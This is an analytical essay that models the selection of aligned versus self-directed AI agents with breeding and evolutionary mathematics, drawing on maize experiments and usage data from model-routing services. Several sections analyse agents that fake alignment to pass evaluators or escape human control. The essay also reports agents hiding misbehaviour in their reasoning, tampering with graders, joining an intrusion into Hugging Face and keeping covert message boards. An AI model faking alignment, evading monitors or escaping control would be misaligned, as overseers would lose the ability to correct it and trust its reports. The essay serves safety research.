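The heritability $h^2$ is the fraction of a measured difference that offspring inherit. The breeder's equation follows from the Price equation, in which $S$ is the selection term. If the offspring of exceptional parents keep only a fraction $h^2$ of their parents' lead, the transmission term is $-(1-h^2)S$, and the two terms add up to $h^2S$.

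Breeders often write the same relation as a gain per year:

$$\text{gain per year} = \frac{i\,\rho\,\sigma}{L}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences that offspring inherit, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a candidate's score and its inherited value. The selection intensity $i$ is how far the kept candidates' average test score is above the average of all candidates, in standard deviations, and $L$ is the length of a cycle in years. If $i$, $\rho$ or $\sigma$ is zero, selection has no effect.

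Suppose a developer's candidate models differ in their aligned rate by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, all of it heritable, and test scores correlate at 0.7 with the true rate. If the developer tests 100 candidates and keeps ten, the average rises by about 12 points. If it has five finished models and keeps the best, it gains about 8 points, and with two models about 4. A developer with only one model, which it has to release, gains nothing, however accurate its tests are.

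*Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs* (Cobb, Juma and colleagues, 2019) explains the limits of each of these factors. Testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100, and still keeping ten, raises the gain by only 52 percent. Accuracy is the square root of heritability, so raising heritability from 0.6 to 0.8 adds only 15 percent to the gain. The paper also describes a simulation of typing errors in breeding records, in which an error rate of 1 percent significantly reduced the response. In many cases, selecting less strictly improved the response, because wrong records are disproportionately common among the top-ranked candidates.

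Shortening the cycle is usually the easiest improvement. A developer that cuts its cycle from a year to three months quadruples its yearly gain, or doubles it if the faster tests are half as accurate. Cobb and colleagues warn that a faster cycle also speeds up progress in the wrong direction.

### A century of selection in maize

The longest test of this approach began in 1896, when C. G. Hopkins at the University of Illinois started selecting maize for high or low oil and for high or low protein. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* reports the results after 100 generations. Oil started at 4 to 6 percent of the grain and reached 20 percent in the high line and 1 percent in the low line. Protein started at 8 to 12 percent and reached 32 percent in the high line and 4 percent in the low line.

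According to *From Means to QTL* (2007), both low lines had reached a limit by 2005 but neither high line had. The high lines may not have reached one because very many genes each had a small effect. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, cites an estimate of about 50 regions of the genome, none contributing more than about 0.3 points to a 17-point difference in oil. Selection could therefore continue for a long time before using up the variation.

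*Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the end of progress in the low-oil line to the limits of measurement, and in the low-protein line to the limits of the plant. Both limits have parallels in AI. For instance, a safety test can no longer rank models once nearly all of them score full marks. According to ProAg's *Low-oil Corn Finds New Market in Beer*, researchers eventually gave up both low lines because the seeds would no longer sprout, and dropped the high-oil line once it stopped improving.

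Selection changed other traits too. *Mean and variance heterogeneity loci impact kernel compositional traits in maize* reports that starch tends to fall as oil or protein rises. According to *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds*, the high-protein line gained mostly prolamins. These proteins contain almost no lysine, a nutrient that farmers supply by adding soybean to maize feed. Breeders who selected on total protein therefore got more protein, but not the kind that animals most needed.

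After 48 generations, researchers reversed selection in some plants from the low lines, and oil and protein rose again quickly, so decades of selection had not fixed these traits. If this carries over to AI, people could steer a misaligned population back, but rivals or careless buyers could also undo alignment that took many cycles to build.

The experiment gives little support to long-range forecasts. In *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, Leng (1961) compared predictions with 61 generations of results. Predictions made by extending the trend line were seriously wrong in at least nine of 12 cases, and those from a selection-response formula were little better. The one-trait equation has the same weakness as the two-trait version described earlier, and Hill notes that, strictly, it predicts only the first generation.

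### When steering outweighs cost and copying errors

In a population of two types, steering has to pay for the cost of alignment and also replace the aligned agents that copying errors turn into misaligned ones. Let a self-directed agent have a fitness of 1, and let people give an aligned agent an advantage $b$, measured on the same scale. A fraction $\mu$ of its successors loses its values. The aligned type persists only if $(1-c+b)(1-\mu)$ exceeds 1, or

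$$b > c + \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} \approx c + \mu$$

If a value lowers an agent's copying rate by 5 percent and 1 percent of copies lose the value, the advantage people give to agents that hold it has to exceed about 6 percent in every generation for the value to persist. If people reward the right agents only 90 percent of the time and the wrong ones otherwise, the reward has to exceed about 7.5 percent.

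The condition assumes that people can steer the whole population. The Illinois researchers never brought in outside maize, and Cobb and colleagues point out that breeders who keep crossing in old or exotic plants make slower progress than those with a closed population. Suppose steering raises the average aligned rate by 2 percentage points per generation, and then newcomers that nobody steered replace a fraction $n$ of the population. The steered agents' lead over the newcomers grows until inflow cancels the gain, at

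$$\frac{2(1-n)}{n} \text{ points}$$

which is 38 points if $n$ is 5 percent, 18 points if it is 10 percent and 8 points if it is 20 percent. A developer could run the same selection programme forever without getting past this plateau.

Inflow has a similar effect on the balance between selection and miscopying. In the earlier example, with a 5 percent fitness disadvantage and 1 percent miscopying, misaligned agents made up 20 percent of the population. If 2 percent of each generation consists of misaligned newcomers, the misaligned share settles at about 60 percent. At 4 percent inflow, almost no aligned agents remain. If inflow is 2 percent but half of the newcomers are aligned, the misaligned share is about 31 percent.

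These figures depend on people being able to steer newcomers once they arrive. Agents that stay beyond anyone's control are a harder problem. If 90 percent of agents belong to a steered sector that grows by 20 percent per generation, and the rest belong to an unsteered sector that grows by 25 percent, the unsteered sector becomes larger after 54 generations (13 to 54 years with Lo and Zhao's cycle lengths). How well people steer their own sector doesn't change that date, unless steering also changes the sector's growth.

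### Penalties and the agents that avoid them

People can also steer selection by holding back agents that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao model a penalty $\pi$, the fraction by which people reduce such an agent's copying. As shown earlier, if evaluation is perfect, the penalty works as long as it exceeds the cost of alignment. The fuller model adds two types of agent that avoid the penalty, and its evaluators misjudge both aligned and self-directed agents at rate $\epsilon$. It has no shocks or rewards.

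In the table, the cost of alignment and the error rate are both 0.10. The last four columns give growth at four penalties, relative to that of a self-directed agent with no penalty.

| Type | Behaviour | Growth | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Ignores the penalty | $1-(1-\epsilon)\pi$ | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.550 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | Serves people at cost $c$ | $(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi)$ | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.855 | 0.819 |
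| Displaying | Pays $c_D$ = 0.15 to look aligned | $1-c_D$ | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escaping | Pays $c_E$ = 0.20 to copy itself outside human control | $1-c_E$ | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Compliant agents outgrow the other three types only if

$$\frac{c}{1-2\epsilon+c\epsilon} < \pi < \frac{\min(c_D, c_E)-c}{\epsilon(1-c)}$$

which in this example means a penalty between about 0.12 and 0.56.

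When the penalty is below 0.12, self-directed agents lose less fitness than agents that serve people. This bound is higher than the 0.10 fitness loss from alignment because evaluators miss some self-directed agents and punish some compliant ones. Above 0.56, these mistaken punishments make compliant agents less fit than agents that only display alignment. A compliant agent loses 0.10 from alignment and loses more whenever an evaluator misjudges it, while a displaying agent loses 0.15 and is never punished. At a penalty of 0.9, the compliant agent's expected loss is larger, so selection favours looking aligned.

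No penalty works if displaying or escaping lowers fitness no more than alignment does, and even a slightly larger reduction may be too small. With these numbers, no penalty works if displaying lowers fitness by less than about 0.111 or if the error rate exceeds 27 percent.

A penalty inside the range may still work very slowly. Compliant agents have their largest lead over the next best type, about 4 percent, at a penalty of about 0.17. At a penalty of 0.5, they lead displaying agents by only 0.6 percent, and the odds of displaying agents would take about 118 generations to halve. If 1 percent of compliant agents' successors also lose their values, a 0.6 percent lead is too small to sustain the compliant type, and the range shrinks to between 0.13 and 0.46.

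The upper bound depends heavily on the assumption that displaying agents always pass. If evaluators caught 5 percent of them and still misjudged 10 percent of compliant agents, compliance would win at every penalty from 0.12 up to a complete ban. The assumption isn't absurd, though, because an agent that selection has tuned to its evaluators may well pass more often than an honest one.

Lo and Zhao cite two cases of similar behaviour. When researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, the models learned to conceal it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. These cases make displaying and escaping plausible, but they do not show that successors inherit such behaviour or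 how much it reduces the number of copies made, so the values of 0.15 and 0.20 are only illustrations.

### Which decisions change which parameter

Compute allocation and release decisions set the penalty $\pi$, because they determine how many copies of a model exist in the next cycle. Better evaluators make fewer mistakes, which lowers $\epsilon$, and are harder to fool, which raises $c_D$. Security around model weights and data centres raises $c_E$, and cheaper methods of alignment training lower $c$. The next table starts from the example and changes one parameter at a time.

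| Change | Penalties at which compliance wins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Error rate falls to 0.05 | 0.11 to 1 |
| Error rate rises to 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| Displaying costs 0.20 | 0.12 to 1 |
| Displaying costs 0.11 | None |
| Alignment costs 0.05 | 0.06 to 1 |

Buyers can penalise agents by refusing those that fail an evaluation, or reward them by paying more for those that pass. If displaying agents always pass, too large a reward favours them, because they collect every reward while compliant agents miss a tenth of them. In the example, compliance wins if the reward is between 12.5 and 50 percent of an agent's normal yield. A buyer who wants to pay more should improve the evaluation first.

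People also need to stay able to impose a penalty. In an extension of the model, Lo and Zhao let the penalty's strength depend on the share of people who can still manage without AI. Keeping that ability lowers their reproduction by some fraction but protects them when AI systems fail. Selection among humans favours a share equal to the probability of such a failure per human generation divided by that fraction. If failures occur in 3 percent of generations and independence lowers reproduction by 30 percent, only a tenth of people stay independent. Even if a fully independent population could block self-directed agents completely, the penalty would then be 0.10, which is too weak in the example. As with audits, companies could lose the ability to manage without AI much faster than human generations turn over.

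## Estimating fitness differences from data

We assumed the fitness differences in the examples so far. Biologists measure such differences by watching two types compete and tracking the ratio between them. For example, they grow two strains of a microbe in one flask, or count how often each variant of a virus turns up in patients. The same method works for two families of AI models if someone records their shares over time.

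### Regressing log-odds on time

Because log-odds follow a straight line when the fitness gap is constant, a researcher who has a type's share $x_t$ at several dates can fit

$$\ln\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = \alpha + \delta\,t$$

The slope $\delta$ is the difference between the two growth rates. With more than two types in the market, the left side becomes the log of the ratio of the two shares being compared, and the other types drop out. If a generation lasts $T$, the selection coefficient against the shrinking type is $s = 1 - e^{-\delta T}$.

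Suppose a type's share rises from 20 to 30 percent in six months. Its log-odds rise from −1.386 to −0.847, so the slope is 0.539/6, or about 0.09 a month. The other type's fitness per generation is then 24 percent lower than the first's if a generation lasts three months, and 66 percent lower if it lasts a year.

Two dates are enough to calculate a slope, but more are needed to check that the line is straight, which is the evidence that the fitness gap is constant. With small samples, the slope is also uncertain. If the 20 and 30 percent shares came from two surveys of 200 firms each, the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope would run from 0.01 to 0.17 a month. Usage logs cover billions of requests, so they have almost no sampling error, but a price cut or a launch can move the share for weeks. A regression that treats every week as independent will then give a confidence interval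 that is too narrow.

### Token shares on a routing service

The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to several hundred models from competing developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, analysed about 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, rose from as little as 1.2 percent of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025.

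If those weeks were a year apart, the slope is about 0.30 a month, which means the odds grew by about a third every month. But this exaggerates the trend because it compares the lowest week with the highest. The log-odds also did not rise in a straight line, which would have given an average share of about 10 percent over the year, while the actual average was 13 percent. Usage jumped when developers released strong open models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and part of each gain lasted.

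Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied stock prices in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* using a longer OpenRouter record of 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026. An appendix reports open-weight models' shares of all usage in the first and last weeks, which give the slopes.

| Share of | First week of 2024 | Mid-April 2026 | Slope per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 90.6% | 45.2% | −0.090 |
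| Tokens | 84.4% | 48.4% | −0.064 |
| Dollars spent | 48.1% | 15.3% | −0.060 |

Over these 27 months, the odds of open-weight models more than halved each year on all three measures. But Aubakirova and colleagues put the token share of open-weight models at about a third in late 2025, and a rise from that level to 48 percent by April 2026 gives a slope of about +0.14 a month. The two studies may classify some models differently, but the sign of the estimate depends on the time window. It is also unclear which row measures fitness, since dollars pay for a developer's next training run, while tokens are closer to the number of copies running.

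The conversion from a benchmark loss to a selection coefficient assumed that an advantage compounds, and the same data can help test this. Borri and colleagues found that 5.4 percent of accounts trying a closed model for the first time were still active on it in the twelfth week, compared with 4.8 percent for open-weight models. Most new users therefore do not carry over to the next generation. Aubakirova and colleagues found exceptions among early adopters, where about 40 percent of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using the model five months later. An advantage may compound among such users but have to be regained among everyone else.

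OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens, and developers are probably overrepresented among its customers. Company surveys could cover firms that buy directly from model developers. But a survey of which suppliers firms use counts a firm running a small pilot the same as one that runs everything on one model, and an annual survey adds only one point a year to the regression.

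### Family trees on Hugging Face

Routing data show which models people use, but not how models descend from one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It compares each fine-tuned model with its parent, using the descriptive data that developers post with their models.

The licence changed in 15 percent of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, and the task the model performs changed in 23 percent. If every step carried the same 15 percent risk, only 44 percent of lines would keep the same licence through five generations. The 20 most common licences can be ordered so that 84 percent of the changes run in one direction, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones. For instance, Google's Gemma licence, which forbids certain uses, was most often replaced by licences without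 use restrictions. Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, because developers who adapt the same model tend to change it in the same way.

A model that treats copying errors as random would not capture this. In the Price equation, the transmission term for licences is large and has a consistent sign. Whether the same holds for values is unknown. A developer can change a licence label without changing the weights, and Laufer and colleagues did not test behaviour.

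The trees also show which models leave the most descendants. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) fits a model of how scientific papers gather citations to the number of fine-tuned versions each AI model accumulates. The curves fit most AI models well. One of the citation model's three parameters is called relative fitness, but it describes how many versions an AI model gathers over its life, not its growth advantage per generation, so it cannot stand in for $s$ in the replicator equation.

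### What spoils the estimate

A slope measures the whole difference in growth between two lineages, including the part caused by differences other than values. Suppose the more aligned of two model families gains 0.09 a month in log-odds. Better capability might contribute +0.10, a lower price +0.02 and alignment −0.03. The slope would be the same if alignment contributed the entire gain.

More lineages would help, but there are few. Five developers provide four independent differences in growth rate. A regression of those differences on capability, price, marketing and alignment has four coefficients, so it fits any data perfectly and leaves no data to test it with.

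Price is the easiest factor to observe, but even its effect is uncertain. Borri and colleagues estimated how token use responds to the posted prompt price of open-weight models. Comparing models on the same day, they found that a 1 percent higher price went with 0.45 percent fewer tokens. When they also allowed for fixed differences between models, the figure was 1.17 percent. When they compared companies hosting the same model on the same day, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With these figures as the price response $\eta$, a 5 percent loss of accuracy that raises the cost of every job lowers fitness by between 0 and about 6 percent, and only if the loss compounds. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the price of cheap models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices show hardly any trend.

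How a model is distributed can matter as much. Programming made up more than 80 percent of the use of xAI's models for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied. In late November 2025, the mix of uses suddenly broadened while some consumer applications were offering an xAI model for free. In a regression over those weeks, the effect of the promotion would appear as higher fitness for the model.

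The customer base also changes. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes new models that take users from rivals from those that expand the market, and reports that OpenRouter's traffic grew from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day. Growth on that scale can shift market shares by changing the mix of users. Suppose 60 percent of professional users and 20 percent of hobbyists choose model A, and hobbyists grow from a fifth of the market to three fifths. A's share falls from 52 to 36 percent even though no user has switched models. The decline stops once the mix of users settles, so it would be wrong to extrapolate the trend.

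Values are the hardest part to measure. OpenRouter's records contain no text, so researchers can't use them to check how an agent treated the people it affected. They would have to add safety scores from another source, and errors in those scores would shrink the estimated effect. If a score correlates at 0.5 with actual alignment, a true fitness loss of 5 percent per standard deviation of alignment would be estimated as 2.5 percent per standard deviation of the score.

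An experiment could avoid most of these problems. A routing service could send jobs at random to two versions of one model, at the same price, that differ only in safety training, and count how many customers come back. About half of new accounts use a provider again within 12 weeks. Detecting a 1 percent difference in that share would take roughly 157,000 accounts per version. This is feasible, since the cohorts Borri and colleagues followed contain 0.5 to 2.1 million accounts per provider. The experiment would measure the fitness effect of one kind of safety training among one service's customers.

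### Selection inside a training loop

Within a training process, the researcher controls the price, release date and customer, and can score the value directly. The July 2026 experiment described earlier therefore gives the cleanest estimates so far. In that experiment, a judge repeatedly kept two of a model's six answers to each prompt for further training.

The author used Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B and measured risk-seeking as the share of answers that chose the risky gamble. For insecure coding, the original model read the new model's descriptions of its own coding habits and graded how insecure they were from 0 to 1. After each round of training, the author measured the value again on prompts the loop had not used.

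The predicted increase in the average score is the standard deviation of the six answers' scores times the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. For example, if the six answers average 0.40, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.6, the kept answers should average 0.58. The breeder's equation also multiplies by the selection intensity, but that is about 0.95 when the best two of six are kept, so leaving it out makes little difference.

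The second step predicts that, after training, the model's value will equal the average of the answers the judge kept. Over 340 rounds, this prediction missed by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. The gain was modest in single rounds but larger over whole runs, because values moved mostly in the first rounds and then levelled off. With the first-round numbers held fixed, the average error grew from 0.100 after one round to 0.130 after four, while the error from assuming no change grew from 0.31 to 0.43.

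Runs also differed by chance. The author added random noise to the forecast, estimating its size from the errors in the data, and the simulated runs ended about as spread out as the real ones. The forecast's 80 percent ranges contained 89 percent of the final values, so they were slightly too wide.

Changing the spread or the correlation changed the outcome. One run had stalled because its answers had become too alike, and adding answers from the original model let the judge move the value again. In another, risk-seeking had climbed almost to its maximum, and a judge that always preferred the safer answer reversed the climb. The author tried each intervention only once.

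Selection on values inside training can be strong, fast and predictable from measurements made at the start, at least in small models over a few rounds. The result doesn't carry over to markets. All six answers had the same price and, in the basic loop, came from the same model, so no other trait could spread along with the values. The judge saw every candidate, whereas customers choose among a few products and rarely see how an agent treats others. Nobody has measured the equivalent correlation for customers, and a training round has no fixed length in calendar time.

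### Users who copy successful assistants

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a market, though a simulated one. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either collective-minded or selfish. The model that wrote each strategy then turned it into code. In the public goods game, players contribute to a pot that is doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gains if at least half contribute. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much.

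The simulated population consists of 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, each user's assistant plays at least four games in groups of 4 or 64. The user then looks at one other user at random and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the two users' payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. With $\beta$ = 1, the setting for the main results, a user copies someone with an equal payoff half the time and someone with the largest possible lead 73 percent of the time. A steady payoff lead of 0.1 then raises a type's log-odds by about 0.05 per generation, much like the 5 percent handicap in the earlier examples. Random changes also replace each user's model or attitude with probability 0.25 percent per generation.

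The results are averages over 100 runs, measured after 2,000 generations. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled from 0 (the worst possible outcome) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

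Selfish instructions spread in large groups in every game, most often paired with GPT-5.4 Mini. In the public goods game, 65 percent of users ran that model with selfish instructions, as did 80 percent in the collective risk game. A few small groups happened to consist entirely of collective-minded assistants and did well enough for others to copy them.

The final shares provide another way to estimate fitness, because they reflect a balance between selection and random changes. An 11 percent share for collective instructions implies that selfish instructions had an advantage of about 2 percent per generation, if the advantage was constant. That small advantage was enough to reduce welfare almost to its minimum.

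Willis and colleagues also varied the strength of selection, $\beta$. In groups of 64, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 4 cut the collective share from 23 to 4 percent in the public goods game and from 36 to 6 percent in the shared resource game. In groups of 4, the same increase cut the collective share in the shared resource game from 61 to 12 percent, yet welfare rose from 83 to 94. The population had converged on Gemini's selfish strategies, which sustain the resource when few players share it. The labels "collective" and "selfish" predicted behaviour poorly there, and someone tracking only the labels would have expected welfare to fall.

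Willis and colleagues present the simulation as showing where imitation leads, not how long it takes. It omits brand loyalty and switching costs, and its value of $\beta$ is chosen by convention, not estimated from how firms change suppliers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the link between short experiments and long-run evolutionary models as an open question.

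### How wide the ranges are

The effective number of competing lineages depends on how their shares are measured. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure concentration, is the sum of the squared percentage shares, and 10,000 divided by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized competitors. On OpenRouter, Borri and colleagues' figures imply that the equivalent number of developers rose from 6.6 to 9.0 between January 2024 and April 2026 by tokens, but fell from 5.0 to 2.9 by dollars. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, which corresponds to a rise from 2.2 to 4.8 equal competitors. The effective population size for drift may be larger than these numbers.

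Release dates give a shorter generation length than Lo and Zhao's three months to a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and three successors by early March 2026, an average of one every ten weeks. Only about a third of the top ten models by spending on OpenRouter were still in the top ten 12 weeks later.

No data set records how often human rewards reach aligned agents, so targeting accuracy could be anywhere from one half to nearly 1. The accuracy people need depends on the cost, which is also uncertain. In the earlier example without rewards or self-restoration, Lo and Zhao's threshold rises from 0.66 at a cost of 2 percent to 0.96 at a cost of 50 percent.

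The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, not confidence intervals.

| Parameter | Evidence | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of alignment ($c$) | Laboratory losses from none to about half of a model's accuracy; price responses on OpenRouter from 0 to about 1.2; no estimate from a market | Below 0 to about 10% per generation |
| Miscopying rate ($\mu$) | Fine-tuning often weakens safety behaviour; licences change in 15% of parent–child pairs, but values are unmeasured | Near 0 for exact copies; 0 to 20% or more for each new model |
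| Generation length | Release intervals, turnover among the leading models | 1 month to 1 year |
| Number of lineages | Concentration of tokens and spending | 3 to 10 leading developers; possibly dozens for drift |
| Targeting accuracy ($a$) | None from markets | 0.5 to nearly 1 |
| Correlation between score and alignment ($\rho$) | Measured for planted values in two small models, where it shifted during training; none for commercial tests | Below 0 to about 0.8 |

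## Converting fitness differences into years

The plausible fitness disadvantage of aligned agents ranges from below zero (an advantage) to about 10 percent per generation, and a generation may last from a month to a year. Within these ranges, the aligned share of the population could fall from 90 to 10 percent in three and a half years, in several centuries, or never.

### The time formula

As long as the fitness gap stays constant, the log-odds of the aligned type fall by $-\ln(1-s)$ per generation. Dividing the distance between two shares by this rate gives the number of generations, and multiplying by the length of a generation, $T$, gives calendar time:

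$$\text{time} = \frac{T}{-\ln(1-s)}\;\ln\frac{x_0\,(1-x_1)}{x_1\,(1-x_0)}$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting share and $x_1$ the final share. For a fall from 90 to 10 percent, the last factor is $\ln 81$, or about 4.39.

| Cost per generation | Generations | Years, if a generation lasts 1 year | 3 months | 1 month | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 437 | 437 | 109 | 36 | 8.4 |
| 5% | 86 | 86 | 21 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
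| 20% | 20 | 20 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The choice of start and end points matters less than the other two inputs. A fall from 99 to 1 percent takes only about twice as long as one from 90 to 10 percent, whereas switching from quarterly to weekly generations shortens either fall by a factor of 13.

### Costs that change with the length of a generation

The last column is easy to misuse because it applies the same fitness loss per week that the fourth column applies per three months. An agent that loses 5 percent of its fitness per quarter loses only about 0.39 percent per week at the same yearly rate, so the fall takes 21 years in both cases.

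The source of a fitness disadvantage determines whether it stays the same per generation when generations get shorter. If safety training takes 5 percent of every model's budget, the disadvantage recurs with each release, so it compounds faster when releases are more frequent. The disadvantage in Lo and Zhao's model behaves the same way, because each instance lasts one cycle and the next population comes entirely from that cycle's yield.

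But data centres outlast the models that run on them. A developer that spends 5 percent of its income on serving people and the rest on chips buys 5 percent fewer new chips but keeps all its old ones, so its compute grows at 95 percent of its rival's rate. If the rival's compute doubles every year, the log-odds of the developer's share fall by 0.035 a year, and its share takes 127 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent, however often either developer releases a model. If the rival's compute doubles every three months, the same fall takes 32 years.

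The ratio of the two growth rates is 0.95 in both cases, so the ratio alone does not determine the speed. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticised biologists for reporting such ratios as relative fitness. The difference between the growth rates, which has units of one over time, drives the change in shares. Multiplying it by the generation time gives a figure per generation. In six of the nine articles he reviewed, readers could not work out the strength of selection either per unit of time or per generation.

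Disagreement about the length of a generation causes similar confusion. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* notes that one study of malaria assumed six generations a year and another assumed two, so the same yearly spread of a drug-resistant strain would give per-generation figures that differ by a factor of three. The paper recommends reporting selection per year, which is also what policymakers need. The slopes from OpenRouter's records are already in calendar time, as changes in log-odds per month.

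### After human control ends

People can currently hold back the copying of agents that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao call the end of this power decoupling and calculate how quickly alignment erodes afterwards. If people then help all agents alike and give no extra rewards, the log of the ratio between a lineage with aligned share $f$ and a fully self-directed one changes in each human generation by an average of

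$$(1-p)\,M\,\ln(1-fc)$$

where $M$ is the number of AI generations per human generation and $p$ the probability of a shock. For a fully aligned lineage with $c$ = 0.05, $M$ = 50 and rare shocks, this corresponds to the factor of 0.077 in the earlier example. At the ends of their range for $M$, the factor is 0.28 for 25 generations and 0.002 for 120.

The aligned share can still be high after such a fall. A population that was 99 percent aligned when control ended would be 88 percent aligned after one human generation and 37 percent after two. A lineage that acts in an aligned way only half the time declines more slowly, to 0.28 of its initial relative size in one generation instead of 0.077.

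The outcome also depends on which lineages survived the period of control. If no fully self-directed lineage remains, the least aligned one present takes over, and alignment falls further only when a copying error produces a less aligned one. If control favoured agents that merely displayed alignment, the change would not be gradual. Lo and Zhao point out that these agents would stop displaying alignment when the penalties ended, revealing self-directed behaviour that was already common.

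Their simulations show a much slower decline. They begin with 101 types, whose aligned shares run from 0 to 1 in equal steps. For the first 40 generations, self-directed actions yield 30 percent fewer offspring and people reward aligned agents. Then the penalty and the reward stop, but people go on restoring agents after shocks, with better-than-random targeting. In the three cases they report, the mean aligned share in the first human generation ($M$ = 50) is at least 0.87, and the median time to come within 0.05 of the long-run share ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations.

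The two results differ partly because the factor of 0.077 compares the two extreme types, while 0.87 is an average over all types and over the whole human generation, so the share at its end could be lower. The extremes also start far apart in size in the simulations. If the reward exactly offsets the fitness lost to alignment during control, the fully self-directed type shrinks to $0.7^{40}$, or about six ten-millionths, of the size of the fully aligned type. Even with a 5 percent advantage after control ends, it would need about 280 generations to catch up. In the meantime, the lineages that gain share are slightly less aligned than the most common ones and have only a slight advantage over them.

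Continued repairs add to the delay because they preserve some of alignment's value as insurance. The long-run shares in the three cases are 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38, and selection becomes very weak near those values. For example, with a shock probability of 0.05, a cost of 0.10 and perfect targeting, a lineage does best when it is 50 percent aligned. A fully aligned lineage grows 1.7 percent more slowly per generation than the best one, but a lineage that is 60 percent aligned grows 0.09 percent more slowly. Its size relative to the best lineage takes 740 generations to halve.

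At three months a generation, 600 to 2,200 generations last 150 to 550 years. At one week, they last 12 to 42 years. The slow decline may still be a problem, because in the case that ends at 0.20, the average stays above 0.87 for decades and then falls below the one-third share that people need in that simulation. The slow pace also depends on people continuing to favor aligned systems when making repairs after shocks. If they stop, the first calculation is the better guide.

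### Why an early decline is hard to see

Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* uses the term "seed penalty" for the time a rare type needs before it noticeably changes the population average, and shows that this time grows with the logarithm of the type's initial rarity. At a 5 percent fitness gap, every tenfold reduction in the starting share adds about 45 generations. Self-directed agents that start as one in 10,000 need 137 generations to reach 10 percent, but only 86 more to reach 90 percent. If a generation lasts three months, those periods are about 34 and 21 years.

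Measuring the rare type early would help, but it takes many observations. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example of a type that makes up 0.1 percent of agents, an inspector has to examine about 3,000 agents and recognise the type when it appears.

Small changes in a common type are also hard to detect. Suppose an inspector classifies 1,000 randomly chosen agents without error, finds that 90 percent are aligned, and repeats the audit later. The true share must fall by about four percentage points before the second audit has an 80 percent chance of showing a statistically significant drop. A fall of that size takes about eight generations with a 5 percent handicap and 38 with a 1 percent handicap.

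Larger audits can't remove the real swings that price cuts, launches and outages cause, but the trend in log-odds eventually outgrows them. If these swings typically move the log-odds by 0.1 per generation, which is about one percentage point at a 90 percent share, the trend from a 5 percent handicap takes 15 generations to become twice as large as the typical accumulated swing. With a 1 percent handicap it takes nearly 400 generations, and aligned agents would already have lost their majority after about 219.

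Biologists looking for selection in the laboratory face the same problem. *A Guide for the Design of Evolve and Resequencing Studies* compares studies lasting 10 to 300 generations, or roughly four months to ten years. Longer studies detected more of the genetic variants under selection, and the extra time helped most when selection was weak.

### How quickly people have responded

The best-documented response to misbehaving agents concerns the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left the first note for other agents in a software package manager that it was not supposed to use for communication. A team inside OpenAI saw such activity in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant it was. They opened a security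 incident on July 5 and rebuilt the service by July 8, but agents re-established their message board the same day. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion the next day.

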